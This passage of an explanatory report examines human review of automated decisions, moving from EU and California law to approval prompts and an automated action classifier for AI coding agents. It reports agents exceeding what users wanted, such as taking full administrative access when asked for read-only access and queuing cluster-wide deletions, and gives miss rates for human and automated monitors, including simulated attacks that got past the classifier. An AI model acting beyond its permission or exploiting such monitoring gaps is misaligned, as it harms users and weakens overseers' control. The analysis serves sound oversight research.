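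Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, however, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Although they mostly ignored the advice, it still reversed the average direction of their choices.

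The pay scheme may have affected the result. The generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one in the researchers' tests, so professionals who followed its discriminatory advice may have been trying to earn more. Real employers and banks have the same incentive, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. But the experiment did not ask anyone to look for discrimination. A reviewer assigned to do that, with hundreds of past decisions to compare instead of 12, might do better.

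*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough. It recommends clearer rules on when to override, and continuous monitoring of the results of AI-assisted decisions. Article 14 explicitly requires neither, though the coming standards could.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that define a reviewer's duties more precisely. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and often let people opt out.

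California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. This definition requires the person to do the analysis, whereas Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do.

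The rules cover businesses, so they would not apply to government agencies, but the earlier cases show what the definition would catch.

| Reviewers | Know how to interpret the output | Analyse it with other information | Can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors using PxDx, as former employees describe them | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Michigan examiners applying the logic trees | Yes | Barely | No |
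| Dutch officials checking flagged applications | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Allegheny call screeners | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes with approval |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition's three conditions separate the clearest cases of nominal review from the Allegheny screeners' work. They do not distinguish good judgement from bad, since the bail judges would meet them even though most of them did worse than the algorithm. They also set no minimum time for a review.

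A business that meets the definition is exempt from the rules, so it has an incentive to employ real reviewers, but also to exaggerate what weak ones do. An earlier draft would have covered technology that was a key factor in a human decision, but the regulator dropped this in 2025. As a result, a lender whose staff analyse each file but nearly always follow a credit score could fall outside California's rules. In Europe, the score itself might still count as an automated decision.

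### Duties, records and grounds to sue

Someone can accept Green's evidence that reviewers often fail and still support these laws, because the laws give outsiders a way to challenge an organisation. A department that breaks its own facial recognition policy may face no consequences, but Uber had to defend its Kraków team in court, and lost. Token staff involvement helped to prevent a class action in Michigan, but it is no defence under the GDPR.

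People can also use the right to information to gather evidence for later cases. In 2026 a Dutch foundation brought a collective action against Uber for drivers in seven countries, under the law's ban on solely automated decisions. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber's system allocates rides and sets drivers' pay without human intervention. The foundation commissioned an estimate of drivers' losses, based on data obtained through access requests. According to the estimate, 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data earned less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are one side's preliminary figures, and they imply that about half of the Dutch drivers in the data did not lose money.

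If the foundation wins, Uber could hardly have a person review each fare, because passengers expect a price within seconds. It might have to rely on one of the exceptions to the ban or change how it sets pay. In this case, the law would mainly limit automation rather than produce better reviewers.

Such cases are slow and need organised support, which the original Uber drivers had from their union. The AI Act will add fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers and deployers that breach their duties. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, even if a person made the final decision. This right partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified.

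The EU AI Act does not itself give people harmed by a decision a right to compensation. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made claims about AI easier to prove in court. New product liability rules, which EU countries must adopt by 9 December 2026, help claimants obtain evidence about complex technology, but they cover harms such as injury and damaged property. A person who wrongly loses a loan or a job would usually have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination law or the GDPR. To win compensation for a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, they would first have to show that the decision was solely automated.

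## Approval of actions by AI agents

Cigna's doctors and Allegheny County's call screeners judged one output per case. An AI agent completes a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, so the person supervising it may have to judge hundreds of actions a day.

Most of the usage figures below concern Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely let the agent work unsupervised, although some of its figures make its original safeguard look weak.

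### Ways to supervise an agent

An approval prompt is a request for a person to permit an agent's next action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default the agent asked before writing any file or running any command and waited for an answer, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

A user can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. If the user does nothing, the agent carries on, whereas an agent that needs approval would wait.

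Reviewing only the finished work takes less attention than approving each action. A programmer can read and test an agent's code before putting it into a product, and throw it away if it is bad. Reviewing at the end doesn't help if the agent has already emailed a customer or deleted the only copy of a file.

Companies have also begun using a second AI model to check each action before it happens. The checker lets most actions through and blocks the others or refers them to a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode.

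Products often combine these methods. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but ask before it sends an invitation. Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts, so the user judges the strategy instead of each step and can still interrupt later. Oversight gets harder when an agent hands parts of the task to other agents working in parallel, because the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow.

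### How people use approval prompts

Users approve nearly all the prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the figure at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. The later figure may be higher because the agent proposed fewer bad actions or because users became less attentive.

The 97% figure understates how much people let through, because many actions no longer produce a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

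People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

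Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not given up oversight but have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder, a news site, interprets the same data as showing that they don't intervene much more often. The reasons people gave for interrupting show little sign of monitoring. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve each action in advance also have less need to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise as experienced users stop doing this, even if nobody watched more closely. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

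Humans seem to be less involved in agents' actions when the tasks are more complex. Anthropic had its model classify actions by agents that its customers had built, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### What an approval rate can show

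An approval rate, like an override rate, is weak evidence of how carefully people review proposals without some independent measure of how many proposals were bad. If one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of proposed actions, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts. That is plausible, but people would reject more plans than prompts even if they read both with equal care, because a plan contains many choices that a user may dislike, while a request to run a routine test contains almost none.

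A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people notice. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

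Testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that checks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the alert fatigue that hospital staff experience, but fatigue is only part of the explanation, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

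Adding the human testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, and 137 of the 937 that it caught, or about 15%. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, much like the successive reviewers in Detroit.

The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Programmers working on their own projects might be more careful. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands each side would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But 13.6% is so low that real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

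Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The flagging could also distort the comparison. For example, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if it prevented no harmful actions.

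### Sorting actions by risk

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode first sorts actions by whether they need a check. Reading and searching files need no check because they change nothing. Edits to files in the project folder also need none, since the user can inspect and undo them. Most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, go to a classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it. Detroit's rule that police need evidence independent of the facial recognition match serves a similar purpose. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

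In Anthropic's earlier published tests of auto mode, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

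Software that sorts actions by risk can help the person giving approvals. Suppose a programmer's agent takes 200 actions a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100 working days, the agent takes 20,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The software flags five actions a day as risky, 500 in all, and these include 17 of the 20 dangerous ones.

| Method of review | Programmer's time per day | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 20 | Safe actions blocked |
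|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer glances at all 200 actions for five seconds each and notices 10% of the dangers | 17 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| The programmer studies all 200 for two minutes each and notices 70% | 6 hours 40 minutes | 14 | 0 |
| The programmer studies only the five risky actions for two minutes each and notices 70% | 10 minutes | 12 | 0 |
| The software blocks all five risky actions itself | None | 17 | 483 |

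Sorting the actions gives the programmer most of the benefit of careful review in a fortieth of the time. Studying every action would take nearly the whole working day, so a programmer who is required to do so will in practice only glance at them.

The approval rates would show almost none of this. The programmer who glances at everything approves 99.99% of actions, and the one who studies everything approves 99.93%. With sorting, the programmer approves 97.6% of the actions that arrive and still stops most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports roughly the same approval rate for its users.

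The weakest assumption is that the programmer notices 70% of the dangers after sorting. Anthropic's testers noticed 17% even early in a session. At that rate the programmer would stop only three dangerous actions out of 20, one more than if they only glanced at every action. Besides sending people fewer prompts, a system therefore has to make the danger clear in each one, for example by stating that a command will delete 4,000 customer records and that no backup exists.

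The arrangement in the last row avoids this problem, but the software blocks almost five safe actions a day. The agent can often find another way to do the work, but sometimes the blocked action was exactly what the programmer wanted.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules to guide the development of the company's own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). Models also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

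These rules govern the model's behaviour, so they are not a review requirement in the ordinary sense. They mainly help with the last step of review, reversing an error. The detective in Porcha Woodruff's case could not get the charges dropped, but a person supervising a model that accepts correction should be able to reverse its errors. Understandable messages and visible reasoning would also help people notice errors, but only if someone reads them.

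Treating a violation as a failure could reduce the pressure to finish by any means, at least for the model. Microsoft planned to take comments for six weeks and then use the code in training. Training a model on a rule does not guarantee that it will follow the rule in unfamiliar situations, so a company would still need other ways to stop the model. Microsoft already requires business customers to put strong technical controls on the actions of applications they build with its AI services, including autonomous ones.

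### Singapore's framework

On 22 January 2026, Singapore published guidance for organisations that use AI agents. The law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes it as a best-practice guide and the first such framework in the world.

According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement, organisations should first limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, then define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". This sorts actions by risk and leaves each organisation to decide which checkpoints are significant.

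The framework also addresses the weakness of human approval. Fintech News Singapore reports that Singapore's regulator names automation bias as a risk with agents, because people may trust a system too much when it has been reliable. The remedies include regular audits, real-time monitoring and logs of the agent's planning, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. An organisation could use the audits to test whether its reviewers notice dangerous actions.

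### The AI Act and general statements

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its oversight duties depend mainly on what an agent does. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally a high-risk system, and its provider and the employer will have the same duties as for any other hiring software. An agent that writes code or manages someone's inbox usually falls outside those rules. An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants may also take on the provider's duties, which many employers would struggle to meet.

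Article 14's power to reverse an output works better for scores than for actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and from the action that follows. A recruiter can ignore a low ranking but can't unsend a rejection that an agent has already emailed to the applicant. The "stop" button is more useful here, if someone presses it before the email goes out.

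Governments also make broader commitments to human control that are too general to test, because they do not specify who must approve which actions or how much time that person has. The White House's national AI framework includes human oversight of public-sector AI, and according to Spatola it has started a debate about whether federal strategy is too aspirational and too weak on accountability.

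The table compares the more specific provisions with Claude Code's two main settings.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Time to review | What the reviewer can stop | Who checks that review occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's approval prompts | The next command or file change | Unlimited, because the agent waits | That action | Nobody, unless an employer does |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Actions the software refers, and the finished work | Unlimited for referred actions, none for the others | Referred actions, or the task if the user interrupts | Nobody, unless an employer does |
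| Microsoft's draft code | Understandable messages and the model's reasoning | Depends on how soon someone notices a problem | The model, which must accept shutdown | Microsoft, for its own models |
| Singapore's framework | What the organisation shows at each checkpoint, plus logs | The organisation decides | Actions at the checkpoints it has chosen | The organisation, through audits |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | Information needed to interpret the output | No minimum | The output or the whole system | Regulators, from December 2027 for uses such as hiring |

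Only the AI Act makes an outsider responsible for checking, and it does not cover most of the programmers and office workers who use agents today.

### How agents differ from the earlier cases

Approving an AI agent's actions is much like the reviewers' work in the earlier cases. A nurse who gets 20 or more false sepsis alerts for each true one learns that dismissing an alert without looking is nearly always right, and a programmer who gets a thousand safe prompts for each dangerous one learns the same about approving them. Both also have other work to finish. Cigna's doctors reportedly had nothing to read, and an approval prompt that contains only an unfamiliar command gives the user little more information.

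A caseworker can take a day to review a fraud finding before it takes effect, but an agent that works without approval prompts has usually acted before anyone looks. Agents can also take too many actions for a person to approve each one. During a security test in July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If each agent had taken only one action a minute, a person approving every action would have had less than a tenth of a second for each.

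A series of actions may also cause harm when none of them looks harmful by itself. Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut the company's data storage bill. The agent lists the folders unopened for a year, turns off their backups, and a week later deletes the folders to free more space. Each step is a sensible way to save money, but together they destroy the only copy of the company's old tax records. A manager who approves each step in a separate prompt may have forgotten about the backups when asked to approve the deletion. Reviewing the plan in advance would help if the plan mentioned both steps. A record that links each action to the ones before it, which Darapaneni and colleagues call "decision–action lineage", would also help.

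In Allegheny County, the screeners did well partly because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. But people often use agents to do things they can't do themselves. A shop owner who asks an agent to build a website may not know whether a command that changes the server's permissions is safe, and more time to think won't help. Anthropic's figures may give too optimistic a picture of such users because the data come overwhelmingly from software work, where people can run the result to see whether it works. Checking an agent's legal or medical work may require as much expertise as doing it.

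Complaints from people such as Robodebt recipients and Uber drivers exposed many of the errors in earlier cases. But when an agent copies a confidential file to a public website, the user and the people named in the file may never find out.

Approval of agents' actions has some advantages over other kinds of human review. The user often suffers from the agent's mistakes, and so has a stronger reason to prevent them than an insurer's doctor has to prevent a wrongful denial. Software can also make an agent wait, restrict it to copies of files, or delay an email for ten minutes, whereas an arrest cannot be undone.

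### Human gates or automated review

Supporters of requiring human approval for irreversible actions argue that most of an agent's mistakes are easy to fix, so a person's limited attention should go to those that aren't. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that share applied to the programmer with 200 actions a day, the requirement would produce one or two prompts daily, few enough to read properly. It would also ensure that someone can explain the decision afterwards, though that person may end up in Elish's moral crumple zone if the prompt gave them no real chance of seeing the danger.

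Requiring human approval for irreversible actions works only if the sorting software recognises them first. Deleting a file is reversible until the last backup expires. Publishing a password can do permanent damage even if the agent removes it a minute later. The 0.8% figure is itself a model's estimate. If the software misses an action, nobody examines it, and if it refers the action to a person, that person may still approve it.

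Supporters of automated review emphasise that software does not tire. The classifier's block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted, while the testers' fell by more than two-thirds. Anthropic also describes cases among its own staff in which auto mode stopped an agent from doing serious damage. One agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing information, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have interrupted model training on hundreds of chips.

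Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its own experiment supports this, but gives much less support to the idea that people should approve nothing, which Anthropic does not argue for. In August it made auto mode the default for many users but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about a small share of actions, and about whether a law or the company should decide which ones need a person's approval.

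Automated review also has its own version of the sign-off problem, since the same company makes the agent and the classifier, and the two may share blind spots. Independent testers can find some of the weaknesses that the maker has missed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of simulated attacks that had got past auto mode. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures do not predict the miss rate in ordinary use, because real users' agents should rarely behave as badly as these attacks.

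Having people audit a random sample of finished actions would be much less effective. In the programmer example, if the software blocked 17 dangerous actions, three would remain among the roughly 19,500 it allowed. Someone who checked 400 of those at random would have about a 6% chance of finding a dangerous one. Random sampling works for an insurer's denials because wrongful ones may be common, but dangerous actions by agents are probably too rare to find this way.

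Planted errors would work better, and they are unusually easy to use with agents because only the text on the screen has to change. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. An employer could show its programmers a fake dangerous prompt every few weeks, as Anthropic did with its testers. Programmers who usually caught the fakes could keep approving irreversible actions. If most programmers did not usually catch them, the employer would learn that human approval was not an effective safeguard before a real mistake got through.
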